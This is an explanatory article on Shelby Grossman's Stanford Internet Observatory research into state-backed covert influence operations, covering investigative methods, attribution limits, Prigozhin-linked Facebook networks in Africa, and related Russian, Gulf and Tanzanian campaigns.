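# Shelby Grossman's Research on State-Backed Influence Operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory

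## How the Stanford Internet Observatory studied covert influence operations

Shelby Grossman is a political scientist who studied covert online propaganda at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research program at Stanford University. She earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2016 and taught at the University of Memphis before joining the Observatory as a research scholar. In *Shelby Grossman*, Stanford's King Center on Global Development lists comparative politics and sub-Saharan Africa among her main interests. That background was useful because understanding what a fake news outlet is doing in an election requires knowing the parties.

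Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, founded the Observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse the internet, and social media in particular. It opened that June with three staff and had ten two years later, by the Stanford Internet Observatory's own count, and it ran until 2024. Stamos had a complaint at the outset, which the Freeman Spogli Institute published in *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time*: people hear that a company has removed 500 accounts and never hear what anyone could learn from them. Filling that gap became a large part of the work. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, puts the output at more than 70 analyses. (Renée DiResta was the Observatory's first research manager and one of Grossman's co-authors.)

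### What makes an operation covert

A covert influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion in which the people behind it hide who they are. The posts themselves need not be false. For example, a Facebook Page, which is a public presence that users can follow, might praise a president for bringing stability. Plenty of citizens may honestly agree, but the operation is still covert if foreigners run the Page while posing as locals. In an interview with Stanford Politics, Grossman argued that the problem with such cheerleading is the deception about who runs the Page, since nobody could prove the praise false.

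An operation is state-backed if a government, or a body acting for one, runs, funds or directs it. Funding an operation is a looser tie than directing it, and the evidence for either varies widely between cases.

Facebook built its rules around deception too. It prohibits what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which groups of accounts and Pages work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing. Gleicher (2019), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the reasoning in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. Most of what these networks post isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech from an honest source, so Facebook acts on the deceptive behavior, regardless of who is behind it or what they write. *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, explained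 that the definition requires fake accounts, which leaves out a good deal of manipulation. For instance, it doesn't cover getting real supporters to post in concert, which is a routine campaign tactic.

When a platform removes a network of accounts, researchers call the removal a takedown. Attribution is the judgment of who ran the network and the evidence for that judgment.

Yevgeny Prigozhin appears repeatedly in Grossman's work. He was a Russian businessman with long-standing ties to President Vladimir Putin, and the United States indicted him for interfering in its elections, according to the Africa Center. He funded the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg company whose staff ran fake American accounts around the 2016 presidential election. He also headed the Wagner Group, a private military company that sent former Russian soldiers into several African conflicts. It was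 unclear who controlled Wagner. Grossman, Bush and DiResta (2019) noted in *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* that some observers considered it less a mercenary outfit than a semi-state force connected to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The term "state-backed" is therefore hard to apply, since tracing a network to a Prigozhin company does not by itself trace it to the Kremlin.

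### From a lead to a published analysis

An investigation starts with a lead. Sometimes a journalist or an activist group obtains an internal document that mentions fake Pages, or the researchers notice odd accounts themselves. Often the platform has already found the network and wants outsiders to examine it. If the lead comes from outside the platform, the researchers can take it to the platform's investigators, who compare the suspicious accounts with private data and may know of others.

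The platform then shares accounts and posts, either with a few chosen researchers or with everyone. Twitter shared the most openly. Grossman told Stanford Politics that after removing a state-linked network, the company put almost all of the tweets online for anyone to download. On June 3, 2020, Twitter gave the Observatory three datasets, the largest of which held almost 37 million tweets from 7,340 accounts, according to the Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey*. DiResta stresses that the platforms chose what to take down and the researchers examined it afterwards.

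Researchers cannot read every post in a dataset of 37 million tweets, so much of the early work is charting. They plot when each account or Page was created. Real users join at scattered times, so a batch of accounts created on a single day, with similar user names and empty biographies, suggests that someone was stockpiling them. On Facebook, researchers check the countries listed for a Page's managers, the accounts that run it. A Page that claims to be local but has no manager in the country deserves a closer look. Researchers also search for posts that appear word for word on several Pages.

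They also plot how each Page gained followers over time. Grossman told the Africa Center that a sudden increase in likes on one Page may only mean that its managers bought an advertisement. She becomes more suspicious when likes on a whole group of Pages jump and then level off at the same times.

All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Three Twitter staff members discuss the example of repeated text in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, a collection of essays edited by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022). Sincere activists also copy and paste, and organizers often coordinate where the platform can't see, so investigators can rarely tell from identical posts alone who is responsible. In the same collection, the analyst Elise Thomas warns against assuming that strange accounts are fake ("People are weirder than you think") and tells investigators to look for evidence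 that would disprove their theory. A shared creation date might be a coincidence, but it would be much harder to explain away if the accounts also had the same 200 posts and the same jumps in followers.

Researchers then read the posts to see whom they praise, whom they attack, and whether their tone shifted after a coup or before an election. They also follow links out of the network to websites, messaging channels and accounts on rival platforms, where the operation may still be active. Grossman and her Stanford colleague Josh Goldstein wrote in Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* that they had repeatedly seen Facebook and Twitter suspend a fake news outlet while its channel on the messaging app Telegram kept running. Finally, researchers judge the operation's reach from its follower counts and the reactions, comments and shares its posts receive.

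The method can only cover networks that somebody has caught. Goldstein and Grossman counted 147 takedowns that Facebook and Twitter announced between 2018 and 2020. They acknowledged that outsiders did not know which operations the companies had missed or chosen not to publicize, and that takedowns are probably more common where investigators spend more time looking. Samantha Bradshaw, another researcher at the Observatory, complained to Stanford Politics that the datasets came with very little information about whether they were representative samples.

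### Who can see what

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) and NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) both divide the evidence for attribution into technical, behavioral and contextual categories. This division helps show why platforms and outsiders need each other.

Platforms hold most of the technical evidence, including IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), login patterns, devices and connections among accounts. If forty seemingly unrelated accounts all log in from one phone, they are almost certainly connected, but outsiders can't see those logins. Platforms don't always share this material afterwards. In one investigation that relied on data from Twitter and from Meta, Facebook's parent company, neither company's files included the technical details, and the Stanford researchers said this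 limited their analysis, SC Media reported in *Report details social media takedown of pro-Western influence campaign*. Without those details, an outside team can't repeat the platform's attribution and can only check whether the other evidence is consistent with it.

That check is useful because a platform's investigators mostly see their own platform. Outsiders can follow an operation from Facebook to Twitter to a website, and they can bring in people who speak the language and know which politicians are feuding. DiResta recalls that the extra evidence didn't always support a platform's description of a network.

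Posting times can expose an account's false location, though an operator with a scheduling tool could defeat this method. In the collection by Smith and colleagues, Jacob Wallis describes how the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, studied removed Twitter accounts that gave locations all over the world. The accounts' posting times matched working hours in Beijing.

Even a Page manager's correct location doesn't show who gives the orders. The country Facebook displays for a manager is better evidence than the manager's own claim, because the company works it out from its own information. But if a ministry in one country hired a marketing firm in another, and the firm paid freelancers in a third, Facebook would display the freelancers' country. A good investigator at Facebook might trace the network to the firm, but the contract and instructions would be in emails Facebook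 never held, and the payments would have gone through a bank. Goldstein and Grossman write in their Brookings article that technical signs may point to a marketing firm, but the platform will probably lack digital evidence of who ordered the network.

Linking a contractor to a government takes a different kind of document. Wallis's colleagues once found tender papers connecting a company that ran propaganda channels on YouTube to the regional government of Xinjiang in China, and the papers let them attribute the channels to the Chinese government with high confidence. Without such documents, researchers can usually attribute an operation only to the contractor.

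Goldstein and Grossman found that Facebook and Twitter named a specific actor in a growing share of takedowns, from 47 percent in 2018 to 62 percent in 2019 and about 76 percent in 2020. But a company counted as a specific actor, even if its client was unknown. *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, another study from NATO StratCom COE in Riga, concluded that most takedowns name proxies rather than governments. Stamos cautioned journalists tempted to fill in the missing name that "the sexiest explanation is usually not true", a line First Draft used in the headline of *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*.

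### Effort and effect

Who ran an influence operation, what it did and whether it changed anything are separate questions. An investigator can be certain who ran a network that nobody read, or can document a popular one in detail without learning who paid for it. Investigators can usually establish what an operation did most easily, since the posts survive in the data, and have by far the most difficulty establishing whether it changed anyone's mind or vote.

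DiResta warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". A count of posts measures how hard the operators worked, and on its own it can make a campaign look more formidable than it was. By her account, six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections produced 705,864 tweets in total, and 592,333 of them (84 percent) got no likes.

Interactions are a better measure because they require a response, but that response may come from another fake account, and operators can buy likes from commercial sellers. The standard tools also miss part of the audience. Thomas points out that CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread, covered Pages, public groups and verified profiles but not shares by ordinary users or in private groups. Fake activity can therefore inflate an interaction count while missing data lowers it, and there may be no way to tell which error is bigger.

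A like from a real person doesn't show that a post changed that person's mind, because they may have already agreed with it. To measure an effect, a researcher would need to know who saw the posts and compare them with similar people who did not. Bradshaw raised this problem with Stanford Politics when discussing Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. There was no control group and no clear record of who saw which posts, and voters were also hearing from friends, television and newspapers.

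In the collection by Smith and colleagues, veteran investigator Ben Nimmo offers a partial way around this with his Breakout Scale, which ranks an operation from one to six by how far its content travels. In Category One, the content stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it spreads to several platforms or several communities, and in Category Three, to several of both. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media repeat its content uncritically and Category Five when a celebrity or politician amplifies it. Category Six operations cause, or credibly threaten to cause, direct consequences such as violence or a policy change.

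Nimmo says the scale measures potential impact. The word "potential" matters because a million people can see a post without being persuaded by it. Data on reach therefore can't establish an effect, but they can go a long way toward ruling one out, since posts that nobody saw can't have persuaded anyone directly.

Governments that hire marketing firms to run these operations may not know how much impact they have either. Goldstein and Grossman thought it possible that a firm could meet its quotas without having the impact its client believed it had bought.

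## The 2019 investigation of Prigozhin-linked Facebook Pages in six African countries

The investigation grew out of a September 2019 Daily Beast story about Facebook Pages that Wagner had set up for a Libyan audience. The story's evidence was an internal document from the Dossier Center, a London investigative group funded by the exiled Russian oligarch Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The center also gave the document to Grossman, Bush and DiResta. *The Company You Keep* (Weiss and Vaux, 2020) traces the center's Libyan files to the laptop of Maksim Shugaley, a political consultant for Prigozhin whom authorities in Tripoli arrested in 2019.

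The brief document is dated March 20, 2019, in the translation in The Interpreter's *Appendix 2* (2019). Its author reported that "the Company", the staff's name for Prigozhin's organization, had set up 12 Facebook groups to promote Russia's interests in Libya. Some supported Khalifa Haftar, a commander who was about to attack the internationally recognized government in Tripoli. Others supported Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the late dictator Muammar Gaddafi, and the rest carried regional news. Staff writing for their bosses have a reason to exaggerate. The memo's example post had 12,595 likes, whereas Grossman and colleagues found that posts on the same Page typically got 100 to 300.

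The researchers started with the Page the post came from, "Libya Gaddafi". It was created on December 25, 2018, and had five managers in Egypt and one in Italy. They found ten more Pages that resembled it. Six of the 11 were created on that day and the others over the following four weeks. Most of the managers were in Egypt and none was in Libya, though all the Pages were presented as Libyan. About 200 posts appeared word for word on more than one Page, and the Pages' likes jumped at the same times.

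Facebook confirmed the connection and gave the team data on two more networks it was already investigating. The team analyzed 73 Pages and seven Instagram accounts. The Pages had published more than 48,800 posts, which drew over 9.7 million interactions. They had 1.72 million likes in total, counting a person once for each Page they liked.

Gleicher (2019), in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, listed eight target countries: the six with chapters in Stanford's report (Libya, Sudan, Madagascar, Mozambique, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo), plus Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. His follower counts for the three networks, which count each account once per network, add up to about 1.14 million. Stanford counted likes, which aren't quite the same as follows, but Facebook's total is a third lower than Stanford's even though it covers more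 Pages (83), so Stanford's figure probably includes substantial double counting. Gleicher also reported about $77,000 in advertising by the largest network, a figure people often quote as the total, along with $10,000 by the Libyan network and $160 by the Sudanese one.

In their online summary, Grossman and colleagues said they could not independently verify the leaked document. Facebook did not explain how it had connected the networks to Prigozhin. At least two sources agree on the attribution for Libya. For the other five countries, the attribution depends almost entirely on Facebook, apart from a few clues in the posts. For example, a Page in Madagascar shared a cartoon of Russia as a bear saving Africa from Western hyenas. The New York Times had already attributed the cartoon to one of Prigozhin's companies.

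### What the Pages did in each country

In Libya the Pages promoted both Haftar and a son of Muammar Gaddafi, who might have run against each other for president. Some celebrated Haftar's military advances. On others, according to an estimate Grossman gave the Africa Center, about 90 percent of the posts expressed nostalgia for Gaddafi's rule and 10 percent promoted his son. Four more Pages posed as regional news networks and became more pro-Haftar during 2019.

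Grossman and colleagues thought Wagner might be hedging its bets, but the internal files that Weiss and Vaux examined suggest a more deliberate strategy. Company staff had drawn up separate campaign plans that promised each man the presidency. Pyotr Bychkov, one of their coordinators, warned that Haftar would not be loyal to Russia if he won. He proposed strengthening Haftar's opponents until the factions reached a "stable equilibrium", with Russia as the mediator.

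The Sudanese Pages were much blander. Most posed as news outlets, and one of the associated websites, the Khartoum Star, appears to have advertised for eight reporters. The largest Page, "Radio Africa", had about 356,560 followers and published 14,044 posts, more than a quarter of the total for all 73 Pages. The Pages supported whoever governed, both before and after a coup removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. Grossman told the Africa Center that she found few false or biased stories, which she called "kind of baffling". One theory was that Prigozhin was building credible outlets to use in a later crisis. Another possibility raised in the report is that some of these Pages were hacked or were side projects of people whose other Pages Facebook had flagged.

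The message was most consistent in the Central African Republic, where Wagner guarded President Faustin-Archange Touadéra. Nearly all of the 13 Pages praised Touadéra, Russia and a recent peace agreement, and attacked France and the United Nations. Topics included Russian military training and a beauty pageant. When a French broadcaster reported that the UN was investigating allegations of torture by Russian mercenaries, several Pages published long rebuttals. Three of the 13 Pages drew over 93 percent of the interactions.

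In Madagascar, six Pages were each named after a different city. They were created in May 2018 but posted nothing until February 2019, two weeks after President Andry Rajoelina's inauguration. Their posts, written in Malagasy, read like government press releases.

The four Mozambican Pages were all created on September 23, 2019, about three weeks before a national election, and they supported the ruling party, Frelimo. One posted a false story that the opposition party, Renamo, had signed an agreement letting China dispose of nuclear waste in Mozambique. Grossman pointed out that an opposition party can't sign a contract with another government. The post got 2,200 likes and 23 shares, and several readers dismissed it as fake news.

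The researchers could not determine the purpose of the three Pages about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. "Les Echos RDC" mocked President Félix Tshisekedi for months, then began praising him in September 2019. The other two criticized his predecessor, Joseph Kabila. Russia had backed the settlement that left both men with power, so attacking either of them made little sense as Russian policy. Only two posts across the three Pages mentioned Russia.

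### How much of the engagement was real

The Congolese Pages also had the strangest numbers. Here they are beside "Kodóro236", one of the most popular Pages in the Central African Republic:

| Page | Followers | Posts | Interactions | Interactions per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodóro236 | about 1,200 | 593 | about 19,600 | 33 |
| Congo Actu | 716 at most | 123 | 94,400 | 767 |
| Patriotisme Congolais | 2,427 | 157 | over 150,000 | over 955 |
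| Les Echos RDC | 5,533 | 127 | 82,900 | 653 |

"Congo Actu" got 1,183 reactions to its first post, more than the number of followers it ever had. This doesn't prove that the reactions were fake, because people can react to a post without following the Page, and an advertisement would have shown it to strangers. But most of the Page's interactions came in its first two weeks, when a new Page should have its smallest audience. In Mozambique, each of the four Pages got at least 1,200 likes on a generic welcome post, more than real interest in such a post would plausibly explain.

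The Libyan Pages gained likes in simultaneous jumps, which looked suspicious. There were at least four jumps with level stretches in between, so Grossman's team named the chart the "staircase plot". Buying likes for every Page at once would produce this pattern, but so would running one advertising campaign for all of them, and the Libyan network did buy ads. The staircase is therefore good evidence that one team managed the Pages, but weaker evidence that the likes were fake. In either case, the operators' spending could have produced much of the growth.

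This makes the headline totals hard to interpret. The three Congolese Pages supplied only about 3 percent of the 9.7 million interactions, so leaving them out would change little, but nobody knows how much of the rest was also artificial. Grossman and colleagues thought the operation had probably reached many millions of people, which is more than these figures can support. Grossman told the Africa Center that the engagement suggested the content had resonated, but added that she couldn't say whether all the accounts were authentic. One Libyan commented on a Page nostalgic for Gaddafi that its author had apparently never lived under him. Hostile comments like this are better evidence of real readers, since the operators had no obvious reason to buy them.

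### Franchising

The IRA's staff in St. Petersburg had written their posts for Americans themselves, often in bad English. In Africa, Grossman said in the same interview, Prigozhin seemed to be paying more local people to create the content, which she called franchising. The writing was better, and the locations Facebook displayed for the Pages' managers looked harmless. A Libyan who checked the managers of "Libya Gaddafi" would mostly have seen Egypt listed, where many Libyans live.

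Evidence suggests that people in Africa helped run the Pages. An Instagram account connected to the Libyan Pages belonged to someone associated with a digital marketing business, and Grossman suspected that an Egyptian firm managed the Pages. Gleicher reported that the networks used fake accounts as well as real accounts of people from Egypt, Sudan, Madagascar and Mozambique. Grossman told Coda Story, for its article *The Russian disinformation machine turns its attention to Africa*, that locally hired journalists often ran the Pages.

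The pattern had exceptions. Some managers of the Sudanese Pages were in Russia. Managers in Madagascar, over a thousand miles away, ran all three Congolese Pages and helped run most of the Central African ones. Local people also may not have written everything, since some of the Central African posts were so bureaucratic in tone that they might have come from a foreign ministry.

Franchising creates another problem for researchers, because a contractor may have several clients. Facebook's data included the Page of a Malagasy parliamentary candidate, and Grossman and colleagues could not tell whether he was part of a Russian plan or simply had his Page run by someone who also ran others in the network. The same might be true of the puzzling Congolese Pages.

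After finishing its work on Libya, the team asked whether it could have tied the Pages to Russia without the leaked document. Grossman told the Africa Center that it could not have. The 11 Pages had enough in common to show that the same people ran them, but nothing on them linked them to Prigozhin.

RIA FAN, a news outlet linked to Prigozhin, published a point-by-point rebuttal. By Grossman's account, it reproduced the report's table of Libyan managers and argued that Facebook was censoring African voices because it did not want Egyptians managing Pages. Grossman took this as evidence that franchising was a deliberate strategy. That inference seems weak, since the outlet could have come up with the argument about Egyptian managers after the fact. An Egyptian may legitimately run a Page about Libya, but Facebook said it removed the Pages because the operators had used fake accounts to misrepresent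 themselves, and pointing to real Egyptians does not answer that. According to StopFake's *Facebook moves to curb Russian interference in African politics*, the press office of Prigozhin's company Concord responded with a crude proverb about a barn whose sign doesn't match the firewood inside.

### Uniting people or dividing them

Grossman and colleagues' other main conclusion was that the African Pages were mostly meant to unite people around politicians aligned with Russia. In the United States, the IRA had instead created opposing groups and encouraged them to clash.

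This fits Madagascar and the Central African Republic well. The latter had a little opposition content, including a Page that posed as a supporter of the opposition politician Anicet-Georges Dologuélé, while another Page published a 16-part diatribe against him. The fake supporter's Page had only four posts, so the researchers were right to treat it as minor.

Libya is a poor fit for Bychkov's equilibrium, which needed rival factions that could hold each other in check. Promoting Haftar while his army attacked Tripoli meant taking a side in a civil war. Prigozhin may also have wanted to win Gaddafi's supporters over to Haftar, but if so, it went poorly. According to another leaked document, used in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Blurring the lines of media authenticity*, the Russian side owned half of Aljamahiria TV, the successor to Gaddafi's state broadcaster. The channel began to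 favor Haftar in December 2019. After Gaddafi supporters on Facebook mocked its "Hafterization", it backed off and even called him a war criminal.

A narrower version of the finding is better supported. The Pages usually promoted politicians whom Russia was working with, most often those in power, and disparaged their opponents, though the Congolese Pages don't fit this pattern either. Whether the content united or divided people depended on the country.

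### African politicians and African grievances

One objection to this kind of research is that it makes Africans look like passive targets. Many people in France's former colonies are angry at France for their own reasons, and a Central African who liked an anti-French post may have needed no persuading. In a later strategy document, probably from August 2023, Prigozhin's staff proposed to exploit existing discontent with the former colonial powers, according to IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026).

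African politicians also used the Russians. Haftar had his soldiers put paper stickers of Russian license plates on their vehicles to exaggerate his foreign support, and Weiss and Vaux write that Company employees had to remove them. Grossman thought it likely that many of the governments benefiting from the Pages knew what was going on. Internal files from 2024 also suggest that African politicians sought Russian help. Layan and Peruchon (2026), in *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs*, describe a request from a senior official of Namibia's ruling party for money to pay activists and print T-shirts. They also cite a claim that Fikile Mbalula, now secretary general of South Africa's ruling party, asked the Company for help with the 2019 election. Mbalula denies that the party ever sought or received Russian support.

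If ruling parties were asking for this help, some of what looks like foreign interference was also domestic campaigning with a foreign contractor. Grossman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was hard to separate domestic actors from foreigners working for them, or from foreigners pursuing their own interests.

### After Prigozhin

Facebook removed more Prigozhin-linked networks in December 2020, but the operations continued after the takedowns and after Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after leading a mutiny. Russia's defense ministry has since tried to replace Wagner's fighters with its own Africa Corps. Africanews reported in *Russian spy agency takes over Wagner operations in Africa* (2026) that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken over the influence work.

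Much of what outsiders know about the takeover comes from 76 internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages, that an anonymous source sent to The Continent, a pan-African newspaper. Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado explain in *Propaganda Machine* (2026) that a group of news organizations checked the documents against open sources and earlier investigations and consulted European security officials. An outside specialist who examined the documents for All Eyes On Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) found their language and formatting typical of a Russian organization, but qualified his assessment with "if confirmed authentic".

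The link to the SVR rests partly on other documents. In *Sixty Russian agents identified*, Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026) obtained a list of questions that an SVR-affiliated agent put to the Company before a meeting in December 2023. One was how the Company would spend the money so that it looked normal to Russian regulators. Five days after the meeting, two front companies signed a contract. The 2019 investigation lacked this kind of evidence about who paid whom. The evidence makes the term "state-backed" much easier to defend for the Company's work since then, but it doesn't show that the Kremlin directed the earlier Pages.

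The successor organization spent about $7.3 million in the first ten months of 2024 and had 98 operatives by May. It still bought fake Facebook accounts, but it often spent over $300,000 a month placing stories in existing media. In August 2024 it paid $340,000 for 516 articles, posts and videos. Pulse Live Kenya, which ran some of the articles, told journalists that it had labelled them as paid content and often can't tell who funds a campaign that comes through an agency. Placing stories in existing media takes franchising a step further, since Facebook would have a much harder time removing a real news outlet that accepted an advertisement than a fake news Page.

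Several people and outlets from the 2019 investigation reappear in the new files. Shugaley worked on a presidential campaign in Chad in 2024 until the authorities arrested him there. Yulia Afanasyeva, who appears on a plane ticket from Johannesburg, ran AFRIC, a supposed research association that also involved itself in African elections. Facebook had given Stanford AFRIC's Page in 2019. Grossman and colleagues had also identified Radio Lengo Songo as an important part of Russia's information work in the Central African Republic, and the Company's budget for May 2024 included money to run it.

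The files also allow a partial check on the researchers' conclusions about Madagascar and Sudan. In Madagascar, they reported, Wagner first backed the sitting president in the 2018 election and then courted other candidates, probably including Rajoelina. Layan and Peruchon describe a similar account from the Company, whose staff found that the incumbent's popularity was no higher than 8 percent and switched to Rajoelina. The staff also took credit for his victory, but the journalists could not establish whether the Company had assembled the bloc of 11 candidates behind him or joined one already forming. The alliance had ended by 2023, when the staff were planning to make Rajoelina "as embarrassing and unacceptable as possible to the West" so that he would need Russia again.

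Grossman and colleagues inferred that the Sudanese Pages were not working for any particular politician because the Pages supported each new government. But Layan and colleagues report that the Company had tried to keep Bashir in power and in 2023 was still working for his release. The inference may be right about the Pages, but it would have been misleading about the organization behind them.

The Company's staff continued to exaggerate their results. They boasted of several successful campaigns against South Africa's Democratic Alliance, but when an outside analysis firm looked for traces of one, "DA Racists", it found only 214 posts. They did better in Namibia, where they forged a letter claiming that Britain was funding an opposition party. They claimed the letter reached 1.7 million people. Nobody has confirmed that figure, but Britain's envoy had to deny the story publicly.

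## Other networks: Russian agencies, Arab governments, Tanzania and a pro-Western campaign

While Prigozhin's IRA was imitating Americans, the GRU was running its own fake news outlets. DiResta, Grossman and Siegel (2022) used this overlap to ask why a government with its own propagandists would also use a digital mercenary, meaning a private firm or group that runs influence operations for others. *In-House Vs. Outsourced Trolls* suggested that a government can more easily deny an operation that somebody else ran, and that outsiders may know newer techniques than an established agency.

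### The GRU and the IRA on Syria

The GRU and the IRA had both posted about the war in Syria, so the researchers compared what each had published about it on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. The GRU mostly wrote long articles for front outlets. The IRA made memes and messages tailored to particular audiences, and these drew more engagement on the same platforms. That remained true even when the researchers added the interactions that GRU articles received after other websites republished them.

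DiResta and Grossman had already examined the GRU's side in a 2019 white paper, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Potemkin Pages & Personas*. The US Senate's intelligence committee requested it and supplied 28 folders of data from Pages that Facebook attributed to the GRU. The main Syrian outlet, Inside Syria Media Center, claimed to collect information on the ground, but the GRU had invented its six authors. Its 5,367 Facebook posts averaged 0.1 likes, according to the Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks*. The outlet had over 19,000 Twitter followers, but the researchers said they couldn't determine how many were real, CyberScoop reported.

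Likes were probably the wrong measure of the GRU's aims. Its fake authors offered their articles to other websites, and 142 domains reposted at least one. Researchers call this narrative laundering, in which a story passes through intermediaries until readers can no longer see where it began. Most of the outlet's 2,014 English articles never spread this way, but a few GRU products reached surprisingly wide audiences. An American military law journal cited a piece on Crimea from a GRU think tank called NBene Group. GRU hackers also used Facebook to post documents stolen from the World Anti-Doping Agency. Few people responded there, but Wired and The Guardian then covered the leak.

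DiResta and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't measure readership outside social media. They could compare the two agencies on only one topic, because nearly all of the GRU material concerned Syria. Some of the IRA's engagement may also have come from click farms, which sell fake likes. Attribution in other takedowns was too uncertain for them to test the theory on a larger set.

Comparing one agency with one company can't isolate the effect of outsourcing. The IRA may have done better on Facebook because it had different goals or more money for ads. The posts also reveal little about whether officials wanted deniability, because showing that would require evidence of how they decided to outsource. Counting the IRA as outsourced also assumes that the Russian state commissioned its work. The tactics overlapped too. In *Fronts & Friends* (2021), DiResta and Grossman noted that Russian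 intelligence services and Prigozhin's operators both used fake think tanks.

### Prigozhin's later networks

The December 2020 takedown included a network of 126 Pages and 211 personal profiles aimed at Libya, Sudan and Syria. Facebook linked it to people involved in the IRA's past activity. The Pages had 5.7 million followers, but the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Stoking Conflict by Keystroke* estimated that only about 1.6 million followed Pages that took part in the operation. Many of the others followed entertainment Pages whose managers may still have been building an audience, and several Pages showed signs of fake engagement.

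The operators took franchising further than they had in 2019, and appear to have handed some of the Libyan work to the media staff of Haftar's army. The network also campaigned for the release of Shugaley, the consultant jailed in Tripoli, and one Page existed to promote a film about him. In Syria, Pages posted grim stories about the lives of refugees abroad, perhaps to encourage them to return.

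Facebook announced the removal of two more networks that day, both involving the Central African Republic. One was linked to Prigozhin and the other to the French military, and each had tried to expose the other as fake. The Observatory studied all three networks with Graphika, a social media analysis company.

A year later Twitter suspended 50 accounts that it tied to earlier IRA activity. *In Bed with Embeds* (Grossman, DiResta and colleagues, 2021) found that Prigozhin's outlet RIA FAN had embedded tweets from the network in its articles to show what ordinary people think, as news sites often do. Some of the accounts belonged to real people and others were fake, including at least one with an AI-generated profile photo. Few of the tweets did well on Twitter, but that mattered less because RIA FAN could present them to its own readers as public opinion.

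The accounts also reached more reputable outlets, in ways that a count of likes would not measure. France 24, a French state-owned broadcaster, embedded a tweet from one of them. Other accounts chatted with Western reporters and offered what they said was accurate information from conflict zones. One person linked to the network founded a news site on the Central African Republic that an American university library lists as a resource.

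### Marketing firms and a Libyan hashtag

In some investigations the researchers found the lead themselves. In November 2019 Libya's prime minister, Fayez al-Sarraj, signed a maritime agreement with Turkey that angered several of its neighbors. On December 8 an account claiming to belong to a Qatari posted the hashtag "Sarraj the traitor of Libya" three times within about 11 minutes, each time replying to someone with a large following. Nobody took it up at first, but then three other accounts posted it minutes apart with similar pictures. By December 12, 993 accounts had used it in 2,429 tweets, a quarter of them within one two-hour period.

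The Observatory alerted Twitter, which confirmed that many of the accounts were related to a network it had removed that September. Further investigation led to a far larger network of 5,350 accounts and 36.5 million tweets. *Blame it on Iran, Qatar, and Turkey* (Grossman, Khadija H. and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from the countries the accounts blamed for everything from terrorism to the disappearance of a Malaysian airliner.

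Most of those 36.5 million tweets probably had little to do with politics, so the total doesn't show how large the propaganda campaign was. Virtually all of the 100 most common hashtags were commercial, and "loan repayment" appeared more than 300,000 times. By comparison, the accounts mentioned Haftar in about 9,000 tweets in 2019. This mixture makes sense for marketing firms, which could use the same accounts to sell cleaning services in Riyadh and to attack Qatar.

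Twitter linked the network to two such firms: DotDev, which worked in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Smaat, in Saudi Arabia. Facebook attributed 55 related Pages to a third firm, Maat, in Egypt. Grossman and Ramali noted in Lawfare that Twitter had attributed an earlier pro-Saudi operation to Smaat and not to the Saudi government. The evidence that states backed the 2020 network therefore rests largely on whom the posts supported and what outsiders knew about the firms. One of Smaat's founders was wanted by the FBI for recruiting Twitter employees to spy on critics of the Saudi government. An anti-UAE website claimed that the UAE government funded Maat, but Grossman and colleagues couldn't assess the claim.

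They also suspected that the hashtag campaign was coordinated with Haftar, who announced a new assault on Tripoli on December 12. This is plausible because a similar campaign had preceded his April offensive, but the maritime agreement alone was reason enough to attack Sarraj that month.

The hashtag did not catch on, and Twitter suspended many of the accounts on December 13. That same day, an Egyptian news site reported that large numbers of Libyans were using the hashtag. Every tweet it embedded came from an account that Twitter later suspended. Grossman and colleagues called this hashtag laundering. It works much like the RIA FAN embeds, since readers had no way of knowing that the trend was fake.

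The Facebook Pages also had few interactions, with a median of five per post in the sample the team could analyze. But researchers had used one of the Twitter accounts as a source. It had about 65,000 followers, and its owner claimed to live in eastern Libya. New America, a Washington think tank, cited the account in a 2018 report on airstrikes as evidence of an alleged American bombing.

Grossman was the first author of two other reports that year on networks in the region. *Royal Sockpuppets and Handle Switching* (2020), by Grossman, Khadija H. and Ross, examined a Saudi-linked network that spread rumors of a coup in Qatar. The other covered the 7,340 Turkish accounts in Twitter's June 2020 release. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, Twitter attributed the accounts to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party, and some of them were hacked.

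### False copyright complaints in Tanzania

A network in Tanzania tried to get other people's posts removed instead of spreading its own. Twitter suspended its 268 accounts in 2021. *The New Copyright Trolls* (Grossman, Giles and colleagues, 2021) explained how the network had exploited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets people ask a platform to take down a post they believe copies their work.

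The operators first copied an activist's tweet that criticized Tanzania's ruling party and pasted the text or image into a WordPress blog. They then backdated the blog post to make it seem older than the tweet. Finally, a fake account posing as a Tanzanian or South African complained to Twitter that the activist had stolen the material. To contest a complaint, the activist had to hand over personal information. At least one target relied on anonymity for safety, so even an obviously false complaint was hard to fight.

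The forgery was careless. One blog post was dated September 27 at 2:19 p.m., but the page's source code, which anyone could view in a browser, showed that it was last edited on October 2 at 2:21 p.m. The operator had apparently created the page at 2:19 on October 2, moved the date back five days without changing the time, and saved it two minutes later.

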